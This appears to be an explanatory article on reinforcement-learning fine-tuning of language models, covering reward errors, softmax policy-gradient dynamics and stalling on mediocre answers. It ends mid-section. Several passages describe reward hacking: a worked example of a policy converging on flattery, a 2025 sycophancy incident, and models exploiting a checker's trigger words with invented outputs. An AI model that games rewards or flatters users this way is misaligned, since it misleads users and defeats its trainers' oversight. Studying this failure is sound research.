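# Attraction to mediocre outputs in reward-based fine-tuning

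## Rewards, policies and what counts as a mediocre answer

Attraction to mediocre outputs can occur when a language model is trained with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer receives a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is for the model to give the best answers it can. Sometimes, however, nearly all the probability moves to an answer that is only better than the model's earlier average, and it stays there for a long time even though another answer would earn a higher reward.

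A prompt might require a response to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. A response can easily meet the first constraint by luck, but will almost never meet both that way. A natural scoring scheme gives half a mark per constraint, so a response that meets both earns 1 and one that only starts with a verb earns 0.5. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with this kind of partial credit in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, and found that it could end up meeting only the easier constraint, even though the scores ranked the responses correctly.

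### Where the rewards come from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a second model trained on people's comparisons of answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual order of work in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The language model first learns to imitate good written answers. Annotators then choose which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, because comparing answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. In one example, the prompt asks who the South African president is. The annotator compared the bare reply "Jacob Zuma" with an answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that political positions change, and preferred the second.

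From many such choices the second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer y a number r(y). The standard link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y to another answer z depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by 2 is preferred with a probability of about 88%. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point.

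Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually replaces the reward model with a program that checks the model's output. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two examples. In the first, the model sums the primes below 20 and puts its final answer in a box, and the program compares that answer with 77. In the second, the model writes a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the program runs a few unit tests, which check that known inputs give known outputs. The reward is often 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails, but some set-ups give partial credit in proportion to the number of tests passed.

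The *ground truth reward* is the score that captures exactly what the designers want, and in practice it is usually unavailable. The *proxy reward* is the score that training uses. A *reward error* is any case where the two differ for some output. Both RLHF and RLVR can have reward errors. Lambert, who belonged to the group that coined the term RLVR, recalls that the method was originally going to be called "RL with Ground Truth rewards", which would have overstated the accuracy of its rewards.

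The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that RLHF assumes that each human annotator has a preference about the answers, that the comparison task captures it, and that pooling the choices of people who disagree recovers a true signal. Any of these assumptions can fail. Some choices express a stable preference, some a weak one that the task helped to form, and some no preference at all. Estimates of the share of wrong labels in public datasets vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts it at 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP, all three with human annotators. These figures depend on the method used to flag labels, and a flagged label need not be a mistake, so the spread is probably more informative than any single number.

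Training on feedback from ordinary users can also go wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

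A program that checks answers by fixed rules may reject a correct answer because the answer key writes it differently, for example as "90°" instead of "0.5π" or "3 hours" instead of "180 minutes". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on mathematical answers. The answers they accepted were almost always right, but on average they rejected about 14% of the correct ones. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers in mathematically identical forms and ran them through four widely used checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. For the two lowest-scoring set-ups, most of the failures came from spacing and punctuation, such as a full stop or a line break after the answer. Another of the four accepted 10,001 where the key had 10,000, because it tolerated small relative differences. Real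 models do not produce these rewrites as often as the test did, so Xin's percentages cannot predict how often a checker would make an error in a given training run.

Unit tests tend to fail by letting wrong programs through. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a report on training a model to repair software, describes a case in which a test written by the model checked only one of the two places in the code it should have checked, so a faulty repair passed and was rewarded. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied this more systematically on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about 3 tests each, using an extended set of about 105 tests per exercise as the stricter standard. During training on the original tests, 2,821 programs earned a reward but failed the stricter tests. On inspection, a little under half of these were wrong, so the extended tests are also only a proxy for correctness,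 though a closer one.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) find the same split. Rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers (false negatives), while tests err mostly by accepting incorrect programs (false positives). They also point out that the intended reward is itself a choice. If the goal is valid reasoning, a correct final answer based on a flawed argument is also a false positive.

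### From scores to probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) therefore suggested in *Back to Basics* that it may be more appropriate to treat the whole answer, rather than each token, as a single action, and most of the theory on stalling treats it that way. For a given prompt, the model is then a probability distribution over complete outputs. This distribution is the *policy*, written π, and π(y) is the probability of output y. The *initial policy* is the distribution when reinforcement learning begins, typically after the model has learned to imitate good answers.

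The simplest mathematical version gives each output its own adjustable number, the *logit* ℓ(y). The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

π(y) = exp(ℓ(y)) / Σ exp(ℓ(z)), with the sum over all outputs z

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a policy with a separate logit for each output a tabular policy. Raising one logit raises that output's probability and lowers every other, since the probabilities must sum to one. A tabular policy is a drastic simplification of a real network, which has no separate parameter for each possible answer, so a change in its parameters shifts the probabilities of many answers together. But in a real network, too, any probability that some answers gain must come from others, and this matters a good deal here.

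The *expected reward* V is the average reward of the policy's outputs, each weighted by its probability:

V = Σ π(y) r(y)

The *advantage* of an output is its reward minus that average:

A(y) = r(y) − V

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the initial policy in the verb-and-alphabet task meets neither constraint 39% of the time, only the verb constraint 60% of the time, and both 1% of the time. This example leaves out responses that meet only the alphabet constraint. With half a mark per constraint, the expected reward is 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.31. A response that meets neither constraint has an advantage of −0.31, one that starts with a verb but fails the alphabet constraint has +0.19, and one that meets both has +0.69.

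*Policy gradient* methods raise the expected reward by repeatedly moving the model's parameters a small step in the direction in which V grows fastest. That direction is

∇V = Σ π(y) A(y) ∇ log π(y)

The last factor, ∇ log π(y), is the direction of parameter change that makes y more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. The first factor, π(y), appears because the model learns from its own outputs, so an output it rarely produces rarely contributes to the update.

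Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so training samples a batch of outputs and estimates the gradient from those. The common algorithms are variants of this idea, and REINFORCE is the simplest. RLOO compares each output's reward with the average reward of the other outputs for the same prompt. GRPO compares it with the average for the whole group and rescales the difference. PPO limits how far the policy can move in one update.

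Many training runs also include a *KL penalty*, which lowers the objective as the policy drifts away from a reference policy, usually the initial one. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift as the difference between the two policies' probability distributions. Razin and colleagues say the penalty is meant to preserve abilities the model acquired earlier, and Liu and colleagues add that it discourages the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. The penalty has become less common, and Lambert notes that many recipes for training reasoning models with verifiable rewards turn it off.

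### What "mediocre" means

An output y is *mediocre* if its reward lies above the initial policy's expected reward, V₀, and below the reward of the best output:

V₀ < r(y) < r(best output)

Shang and colleagues use this definition, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of "mediocre". In the example above, a response that only starts with a verb is mediocre because its reward of 0.5 is between the initial average of 0.31 and the maximum of 1.

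Whether an output is mediocre depends on the model at the start of training, as well as on the output and the scoring rule. A stronger model might already meet both constraints 60% of the time, only the verb constraint 30% of the time, and neither 10% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.75. The verb-only response gets the same score as before, but that score is now below average, so the response is poor rather than mediocre and training will tend to suppress it.

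Whether a response is mediocre also depends on the reward function. If the scorer gives 1 for meeting both constraints and 0 for everything else, the verb-only response earns 0 and is no longer mediocre, even for the weaker model. So "mediocre" must always be defined relative to both a policy and a reward. When the proxy and the ground truth disagree, an output can be mediocre under one and not the other.

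### Three ways to end in the wrong place

Training can concentrate the policy on an undesirable set of answers in several ways, which people often confuse. The invented example below separates them. The prompt asks the model to explain opportunity cost (the value of the best alternative one gives up) with an example, and for simplicity the model has only four possible answers. In the mode collapse and stalling columns, the proxy reward equals the ground truth reward. In the reward hacking column, the proxy's only error is giving the flattering answer 1.0 instead of 0.1.

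| Output | Ground truth reward | Initial probability | After reward hacking | After mode collapse | After stalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with an example about wages | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Correct, with an example about holidays | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Correct definition, no example | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Flattery, no explanation | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
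| *Expected ground truth reward* | | *0.36* | *0.12* | *0.89* | *0.50* |

*Reward hacking* means that training raises the proxy reward through outputs whose ground truth reward is poor. Here the policy has converged on flattery, which raised the expected proxy reward to 0.99 but lowered the expected ground truth reward from 0.36 to 0.12. The optimisation succeeded in finding the output with the highest proxy reward, but the proxy reward overrates flattery.

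In *mode collapse* the policy concentrates on a few of the acceptable outputs. Here it still gives the answer about wages, which is as good as any, so the expected reward is close to its maximum. But it no longer gives the equally good answer about holidays. The expected reward doesn't reflect that loss, because it is the same for a policy that splits its probability evenly between the two good answers as for one that always gives one of them.

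*Stalling* is a long period in which the policy puts nearly all its probability on a mediocre output and the reward hardly rises. The definition without an example earns 0.5, which is more than the initial average of 0.36 but less than the 0.9 that two other answers earn. The proxy ranks those two higher, so the outcome isn't due to the proxy misranking them. The last column shows the policy at only one point in training, and a policy that has stalled may still escape, given enough time.

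Reward hacking, mode collapse and stalling are harder to tell apart in a real training run than in a table. The proxy reward alone would show a healthy rise under both reward hacking and mode collapse, and a plateau under stalling. But a plateau could equally mean that the model has reached the best answer it can give, so diagnosing stalling requires evidence that a better-scoring output exists. Measuring the variety of outputs would not reliably distinguish stalling from mode collapse, since the stalled and collapsed policies in the table are equally concentrated.

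One case resembles both reward hacking and attraction to mediocre outputs. Suppose that only full compliance has any value in the verb-and-alphabet task. Then a verb-only response has a ground truth reward of 0, its half mark is a reward error, and a policy that settles on such responses has gained proxy reward from worthless answers. The difference from reward hacking is that the proxy still ranks full compliance highest, at twice the score, so the policy has stopped short of the best response on both measures, and further progress on the proxy would also be progress on the real goal.

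Reward hacking is easy to explain because the policy moves toward the highest-scoring outputs. Stalling is more puzzling because the training method is built to increase expected reward, yet the policy fails to reach outputs that score higher. Can this happen even when the proxy ranks the best answer first, and if so, why? Shang and colleagues proved in April 2026 that the delay can be arbitrarily long for a simplified softmax policy. The proof does not establish how often or how badly real language models stall.

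## Why policy gradient favours likely answers over better ones

Training can stall on a mediocre answer even when the reward is correct. A policy gradient update pushes each output according to its advantage multiplied by its current probability, so a common mediocre answer can get a bigger push than a rare best one. All the calculations and experiments below use the true reward, and most also use the exact gradient, so reward errors cannot explain the delays, and bad luck in sampling could explain few of them.

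### How fast a logit moves

Suppose that every output has its own logit, as in a tabular policy. Raising ℓ(y) slightly raises π(y) at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)) and lowers every other π(z) at the rate π(y)π(z). Weighting these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the effect on the expected reward:

∂V/∂ℓ(y) = π(y)r(y) − π(y) Σ π(z)r(z) = π(y)[r(y) − V] = π(y)A(y)

Policy gradient follows this slope. If the steps are small enough to treat training as continuous, each logit changes at the speed

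dℓ(y)/dt = π(y)A(y)

Shang and colleagues obtain the same rule from a slightly more general policy, in which each output has a feature vector (a list of numbers) that combines with shared parameters to give its logit. The rule holds when these vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to the others, because a push on one output then doesn't change the other logits. When outputs have similar vectors, a push on one also moves the logits of the others, which can lengthen or shorten a stall.

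By this rule, an output with probability 0.001 and advantage 1 moves 100 times more slowly than one with probability 0.5 and advantage 0.2.

The factor π(y) in the gradient comes from the softmax function. When an output has a probability of 0.001, a small rise in its logit adds hardly any probability, and so hardly any expected reward. Rare outputs also seldom turn up in a batch, but sampling isn't the source of the factor, which is present even in the exact gradient, where every output is taken into account at every update.

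### When a rising logit means a falling probability

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. An output therefore gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the average logit, with each output weighted by its probability:

dπ(y)/dt = π(y)[π(y)A(y) − Σ π(z)²A(z)]

The sum is that average speed. An example with five outputs shows the effect this can have. The best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1 each. These reward levels come from a simulation by Shang and colleagues, but the starting probabilities are invented for this example.

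| Output | Reward | Initial probability | Logit speed | Change in probability per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.00425 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 0.50 | +0.40 | +0.1325 |
| Each of the three bad outputs | −1 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.04275 |

The expected reward is 0.05 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.8 − 0.45 × 1 = 0, so each output's advantage equals its reward. The average logit speed, weighted by probability, is 0.05² × 1 + 0.50² × 0.8 − 3 × 0.15² × 1 = 0.135. The best output's logit rises at only 0.05, so its probability falls at a rate of 0.05 × (0.135 − 0.05) = 0.00425.

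The best output has the largest advantage and a rising logit, but it still loses probability because the mediocre output's logit rises eight times as fast. The expected reward increases at a rate of 0.23, mostly because probability moves from the bad outputs to the mediocre one, so training would look like it was progressing well on a reward curve.

If the best output instead starts at 0.15, with the extra 0.10 taken equally from the three bad outputs, the expected reward is 0.2. The advantages are then 0.8 for the best output, 0.6 for the mediocre one and −1.2 for the bad ones. The best output's logit speed is 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, just above the average of 0.119, so its probability rises at a rate of only 0.15 × (0.12 − 0.119) = 0.00015. The mediocre output's probability rises at a rate of 0.0905.

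Under the same equations, tripling the best output's initial probability cuts the time it takes to overtake the mediocre one by a factor of more than 200. From the first start, the mediocre output's probability passes 99% at about time 80, while the best output's sinks to about 0.02%. The best output doesn't take the lead until about time 33,500. From the second start, its probability rises slightly and soon falls to about 6%, but it takes the lead at about time 140.

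The policy recovers in both cases because the mediocre output's advantage shrinks as the average reward approaches 0.8. The average exceeds 0.8 only when the bad outputs together are less than one-ninth as likely as the best one, because a bad output's reward is 1.8 below the mediocre reward and the best output's is only 0.2 above it.

### Two starts that look almost the same

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, using a three-action bandit. In a bandit problem, each trial consists of one choice and its reward, so picking a complete answer to a single prompt has the same structure. The three actions earned rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the updates used exact gradients with a step size of 0.4.

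Both runs began with 94% of the probability on the worst action. In the first run the best action had 5% and the second-best 1%, and in the second run these figures were swapped. The first policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. The second policy moved towards the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

Under the logit rule, the two runs differ from the first update. In the good run, the best action's logit rises at a rate of 0.042 and the second-best action's at 0.007. In the bad run, the rates are 0.009 and 0.038. Mei and colleagues prove that once the best action's logit is growing at least as fast as every other logit, it continues to do so, and the action's probability never falls again. The bad run doesn't meet this condition at the start, and by the equations above, the best action's probability drops to about 0.4% before it recovers.

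The paper also gives a simple test for when a policy has reached safety. With three actions and rewards r₁ > r₂ > r₃, it is enough that

π(1)/π(3) ≥ (r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂))

For this bandit the right-hand side is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Both runs start far below it, with ratios of about 0.05 and 0.01, so both fail the test, and it doesn't distinguish the good start from the bad one. A policy that fails may still be safe, and we have to use the logit speeds to determine whether it is.

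The test becomes exact close to the second-best corner, where nearly all the probability is on action 2. There the logit of action 2 rises at roughly its advantage, 0.8π(3) − 0.1π(1), and the logit of action 1, the best action, rises at roughly 0.1π(1). So when a policy has settled on action 2, the logit of the best action starts to catch up only once π(1) is more than four times π(3), the probability of the worst action.

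If the second-best action earned 0.99 instead of 0.9, the required ratio would be 44.5. An almost perfect answer is therefore harder for training to move away from than a clearly inferior one, though getting stuck on it loses less reward.

The worst action strongly influences the contest between the other two because actions worse than the favoured one lower the average reward, which gives the favoured action a positive advantage. Mei and Osband (2026) call this mechanism self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Policy gradient updates each action's logit by its advantage multiplied by its probability. The favoured action already has nearly all the probability, so even a small advantage applies almost in full, while the best action's much larger advantage is scaled down by its tiny probability. Actions better than the favoured one raise the average reward, which reduces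 the favoured action's advantage.

If the policy could produce only the best output and the mediocre one, its average reward could never fall below the mediocre output's reward. The mediocre output would never have a positive advantage, so the best output would gain probability from the first update, though perhaps very slowly.

### The softmax gravity well

Later in 2020, Mei, Xiao and colleagues named this behaviour the *softmax gravity well* in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*. A policy over three actions can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner is a policy that always chooses the same action. An inferior action's corner can attract the policy, and the policy changes more slowly near it. In one run with five actions, the policy passed close to several such corners in turn, and its reward levelled off near them.

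The slowdown follows from the logit rule. Suppose the policy gives the mediocre output 99.8% and the best output and one bad output 0.1% each, again with rewards of 0.8, 1 and −1. The logits of the two rare outputs barely move because their probabilities are tiny. The mediocre output's logit barely moves because the average reward is now almost equal to that output's own reward, leaving it an advantage of only 0.0016. All three logits move at less than 0.002 per unit of time, compared with 0.4 for the mediocre output at the start of the worked example. The mediocre output's logit still rises about eight times as fast as the best output's.

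A policy can have the same problem without being certain of any one output. Mei and colleagues' convergence paper gives an example with rewards of 5, 4 and 4, where the policy splits nearly all its probability between the two lesser actions. As the best action's probability shrinks towards zero, so does the gradient, even though the expected reward remains almost a full point below the best. This happens because nearly everything the policy produces earns the same reward. For a language model, that could mean many differently worded answers that all earn half marks.

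Random sampling does little to move a policy away from a corner. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022) show in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* that both the average size and the variance of the standard sampled gradient estimate shrink there. The policy almost always samples the same output, and the resulting update is close to zero even if that output's reward is noisy. They add that a policy can start near a corner if it was first trained on a somewhat different task. This is relevant to language models, whose initial policy always comes from earlier training.

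### How long the escape takes

With only two outputs, one can work out the escape time directly. Let p be the probability of the best output and Δ the gap between the two rewards. The probability equation reduces to

dp/dt = 2Δp²(1 − p)²

While p is small, its growth rate is proportional to p². One factor of p comes from the logit rule and the other from the softmax function, which turns the logit into a probability. Growing from a small initial value p₀ therefore takes p about 1/(2Δp₀) units of time. With a gap Δ of 0.2 and an initial probability p₀ of 0.0001, this is about 25,000 units. If the growth rate were proportional to p, as in ordinary exponential growth, the time would depend only on the logarithm of 1/p₀.

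The experiments in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* agree with this. In one set, a single action was best and all the others tied. When the best action's initial probability was small, the escape time was inversely proportional to it, so making the action ten times less likely at the start made escape take about ten times as long.

Another set consisted of 20 runs with six actions, random rewards and random starting policies. After 30,000 updates with exact gradients, some policies had at least 99% of their probability on the best action. The rest took many orders of magnitude longer to reach that level.

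The paper also proves a lower bound. For any step size up to 1, there is a starting policy that can't escape an inferior corner before

t₀ = C / (Δ · π₀(best))

where π₀(best) is the best action's initial probability and C is a positive constant. Escape here means that the expected reward comes within 0.9Δ of the best reward. The bound describes a policy that begins in a bad place. As Shang and colleagues point out, it leaves open when a policy that begins elsewhere will move there, and how concentrated it will become.

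Two of the paper's experiments used small neural networks, which have no separate logit parameter for each action. In the first, an agent moved through four rooms that contained one goal worth 1.0 and four worth 0.7. With exact gradients, ordinary policy gradient easily got stuck on plateaus because of the lesser goals. In the second, a network learned to classify handwritten digits from gradients estimated on small batches. It also hit plateaus, even from nearly uniform starting policies. These results suggest that the problem extends beyond tabular policies, but they are weaker evidence for the mechanism than the bandit experiments because plateaus in neural networks can have other causes, such as interference between the features that different inputs share.

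### Why a convergence guarantee doesn't prevent a stall

With exact gradients and a separate logit for each output, policy gradient eventually reaches the best output. A softmax policy gives every output a nonzero probability, so the logits could all stop changing only if every advantage were zero, which can't happen while the rewards differ. This argument alone doesn't rule out the policy approaching a worse output forever, but an earlier proof by Agarwal and others does.

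Mei and colleagues add a rate. For rewards between 0 and 1, a single best action and a step size of 0.4, they show that after t updates the expected reward falls short of the best reward by at most

5 / (c²t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has had so far. A shortfall that shrinks like 1/t sounds reassuring, but everything depends on c. If the best action's probability has dipped to 0.001, then 1/c² is a million, and the bound stays above 1 for the first five million updates. Since the shortfall can never exceed 1 anyway, the guarantee is empty until then.

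An upper bound of this kind may be far too pessimistic. In the bandit run with the poor start, where c is about 0.004, the bound gives no information for the first 300,000 updates, yet the policy escaped after little more than 7,000. But the poor start did delay the escape, so any guarantee must depend somewhat on the initial policy.

In a bandit, starting from a uniform policy avoids this difficulty. If all K actions begin with probability 1/K, the best action's probability never falls below 1/K, and the bound becomes 5K²/t. This is of little use for language models, because a policy that gave every possible string of tokens the same probability would produce gibberish, and K would be enormous.

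### Exponential waits in tasks with many steps

When a task has several steps, even starting with equal probability on every action may not help. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a Markov decision process, which is a set of states in which each action earns a reward and leads to another state. Each further step into the future multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, so rewards matter over a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps.

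The main states in the construction form a chain, and no state has more than three actions. The best action gives no immediate reward but leads down the chain towards a reward close to 1. The alternatives give an immediate reward of about 0.5 and usually end the episode. These rewards and the larger one at the end of the chain are all correct.

At first, moving down the chain is the worse choice because the policy has not yet learned to collect the large reward further on. The updates therefore lower the probability of the best action, at least until the policy performs well two states further down. By then the best action is rare and takes a long time to recover. The best actions in states higher up the chain can't recover until this one does, and they become even rarer in the meantime.

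Li and colleagues show that the wait at each state is at least on the order of the wait two states further down, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one state waits 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places further up would wait at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion updates.

For γ above 0.96, a sufficiently large number of states S and a small enough step size η, the number of updates needed to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07 is at least

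(c₁/η) · S^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The horizon appears in an exponent of an exponent. The result assumes exact gradients, a uniform choice of starting state and equal initial probabilities for the actions in each state, so the delay doesn't come from noise or from an unlucky start.

This is a worst case from a task built to be difficult, so ordinary tasks may not behave the same way. The delay also has a different cause than in the bandits. In a bandit, the best action always has the largest advantage, and only its low probability holds it back. In the chain, the best action's advantage is negative at first, because an action's value depends on what the policy does afterwards. The result is therefore most relevant to agents that act over many steps. If training treats a complete answer as a single action, the best answer has a positive advantage from the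 start, though a more likely mediocre answer can still delay it.

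## Which reward errors cause the stall and which prevent it

A wrong score can cause a stall, prevent one or make no difference. In their April 2026 theorem on how long a stall can last, Shang and colleagues compare two runs from the same start, one trained on the correct reward and the other on a reward that scores the mediocre output lowest. If the best output is rare enough at the start, the run with the wrong score reaches it sooner, and its lead can be arbitrarily large. They therefore sort reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial, by how they affect the rise in ground truth reward.

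The logit rule explains most of this. Suppose the proxy adds δ to the score of output y. The average reward rises by π(y)δ, so y's advantage rises by (1 − π(y))δ and every other output's advantage falls by π(y)δ. The speed of y's logit then changes by π(y)(1 − π(y))δ. The same error therefore has a much larger effect on a likely output than on a rare one.

The table shows the effects of five reward errors on the earlier example. In that example, the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.05, the mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.50, and three bad outputs each have a reward of −1 and a probability of 0.15. In the second row, the most likely output's true reward is −1. The fourth row adds a sixth, very rare output. The rates show how fast the best output's probability changes at the start of training.

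| Error | True score | Proxy score | Initial probability | Best output's rate, true reward | Best output's rate, proxy | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad output scored above the best | −1 | 1.2 | 0.15 | −0.00425 | −0.0023 | Harmful (hacking) |
| Bad but likely output given a middling score | −1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | +0.0061 | −0.00425 | Harmful (stall) |
| Wrong score, but still below average | −1 | −0.5 | 0.15 | −0.00425 | −0.0038 | Benign |
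| Wrong score on a very unlikely output | −1 | 1 | 0.0001 | −0.00425 | −0.00425 | Benign |
| Mediocre output given a low score | 0.8 | −1 | 0.50 | −0.00425 | +0.0061 | Beneficial |

### The error that helps

Lowering the mediocre output's score from 0.8 to −1 reduces the average proxy reward to 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9. The best output then has an advantage of 1.9, and all the others have −0.1. The best output's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, while the mediocre output's logit falls at 0.05 and each bad output's at 0.015. The probability-weighted average of these rates is −0.027, so the best output gains probability at a rate of 0.05 × (0.095 + 0.027) = 0.0061. Under the same equations, it becomes the most likely output at about time 8, compared with about 33,500 with the correct reward.

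The benefit takes a while to appear. The proxy no longer distinguishes the mediocre output from the bad ones, so some of the probability that the mediocre output loses goes to the bad ones. With the error, the ground truth reward initially falls at a rate of 0.0085 and dips to about −0.02, whereas with the correct reward it initially rises at a rate of 0.23. The run on the correct reward stays ahead until about time 12, when both policies average roughly 0.72. After that, the run with the error passes 0.8 and keeps improving, while the other levels off just below 0.8. A short comparison would therefore favor the correct reward, even though training on it later stalls.

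### The same error in reverse

If the two reward functions are swapped, the likely output is really worth −1 but the proxy gives it 0.8. Training on the ground truth would bring the best output into the lead at about time 8, while training on the proxy delays this until about 33,500. This is Corollary 1 of Shang and colleagues, and it follows almost directly from the swap. The proxy still scores the best output highest, as it does when a verb-only response gets half marks but only full compliance counts, so this isn't reward hacking. But for nearly all of the delay, the policy produces a worthless answer. The expected proxy reward rises from 0 to about 0.8 while the ground truth reward falls from −0.9 to almost −1, which on a graph would look just like reward hacking.

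Reward hacking in the strict sense requires a bad output to outscore the best one. In the example, a score of 1.2 is enough, but the policy first moves towards the mediocre output. That output starts out more likely, so its logit initially rises at 0.235, against 0.13 for the overrated output. Its probability climbs to about 71%, and the ground truth reward reaches about 0.34 near time 7. The overrated output then becomes more likely, overtaking the mediocre one at about time 19, and the ground truth reward eventually falls towards −1. Attraction to a mediocre output can therefore delay hacking as well as success.

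### Errors that make little difference

With exact gradients and small steps, the average proxy reward never falls during training, so an output that scores below the initial average stays below average. Its own contribution to its logit is always negative. How far below average it scores hardly matters. If one of the bad outputs gets −0.5 instead of −1, its logit falls at 0.086 instead of 0.15, and the best output's rate barely changes. The exception is when the best output gets the low score, because training then suppresses the answer it should reinforce. An output may also gain probability despite a low score if its features resemble those of high-scoring outputs.

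Errors on very unlikely outputs are harmless for a different reason, which is that every push carries a factor of π(y). Proposition 2 of Shang and colleagues puts a number on this. Let Z be the set of outputs with wrong scores, Δ the largest error among them and B the length of the longest feature vector, which is 1 in the orthonormal case. If the initial probability of Z is at most

2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

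then the policy trained on the proxy stays within ε of the policy trained on the ground truth until time T. The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs.

For Δ = 2, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the permitted probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ at T = 1 and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at T = 2. Each further unit of time divides it by about 22,000. It is about 2 × 10⁻³⁷ at T = 8, when the best output has only just taken the lead in the helpful case.

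The bound shrinks this fast because the proof multiplies two worst cases. With rewards between −1 and 1, no logit can move faster than 2B² per unit of time, so the probability of Z can grow by a factor of up to exp(4B²T). A small difference between the two runs' parameters can grow by a factor of up to exp(6B²T), because gradients at two nearby points can differ by up to 6B² times the distance between them. A tabular policy stays far below these limits because a rare output's logit moves in proportion to its tiny probability. However, no such guarantee could hold forever, because a tabular policy eventually converges on the rare output if that output has the highest proxy score.

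Real networks may reach that point much sooner. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but accuracy levelled off too low. When the word was "python", they learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. Accuracy could collapse completely even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers.

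Gupta and Joshi report that the damage followed the reward advantage from the trigger word multiplied by how often the model used the word at the start. This is close to the product of advantage and probability in the logit rule, which suggests that the rule is a fair guide to which errors a network will find. But it also suggests that one should apply the rule to whole habits of answering, because a particular wrong answer may be extremely rare even when the habit that produces it is fairly common.

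Rejecting correct answers did much less harm. Egashira and colleagues found that when the checker rejected correct answers containing a certain mathematical formatting mark, the models stopped using the mark and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. The error underrated some of the best outputs, but the models could easily produce others.

### Random errors

Random errors don't favour any particular output. If a checker accepts a share TPR of correct answers (its true positive rate) and a share FPR of incorrect ones (its false positive rate), the expected reward gap between a correct and an incorrect answer shrinks from 1 to J = TPR − FPR. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) conclude from a simplified model of GRPO that learning succeeds whenever J is positive, and that noise then mainly changes how long it takes. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter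 model on Python tasks, accuracy rose for positive J and fell for negative J.

Their model divides answers into correct and incorrect, so it has no mediocre ones, but a reward with partial credit does. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, scored programs by the share of unit tests passed and flipped results with probability p. On average, this turns a reward r into p + (1 − 2p)r. The added p cancels out of the advantages, and the factor 1 − 2p slows the change in every logit equally. With exact, unnormalised gradients, 10% noise would make a stall last 1.25 times as long but would not cause or prevent one.

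The actual training runs flipped all the results for a batch of answers together. An 8-billion-parameter model finished within about one percentage point of the noise-free result at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%, though the confidence intervals allow for somewhat larger losses. Performance dropped substantially at noise rates of 40% and above.

The number of errors is a poor predictor of their effect. Egashira and colleagues found a case where adding errors helped. A checker that was wrong on one side of the true answer caused collapse, while one that was wrong on both sides, and so made strictly more errors, caused only a plateau.

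### When the labels flip

All five labels in the table are based on the assumption that raising or lowering one output's logit leaves the others unchanged. If the best and mediocre outputs share features, as a half-finished program and its finished version might, then penalizing the mediocre one also penalizes those shared features.

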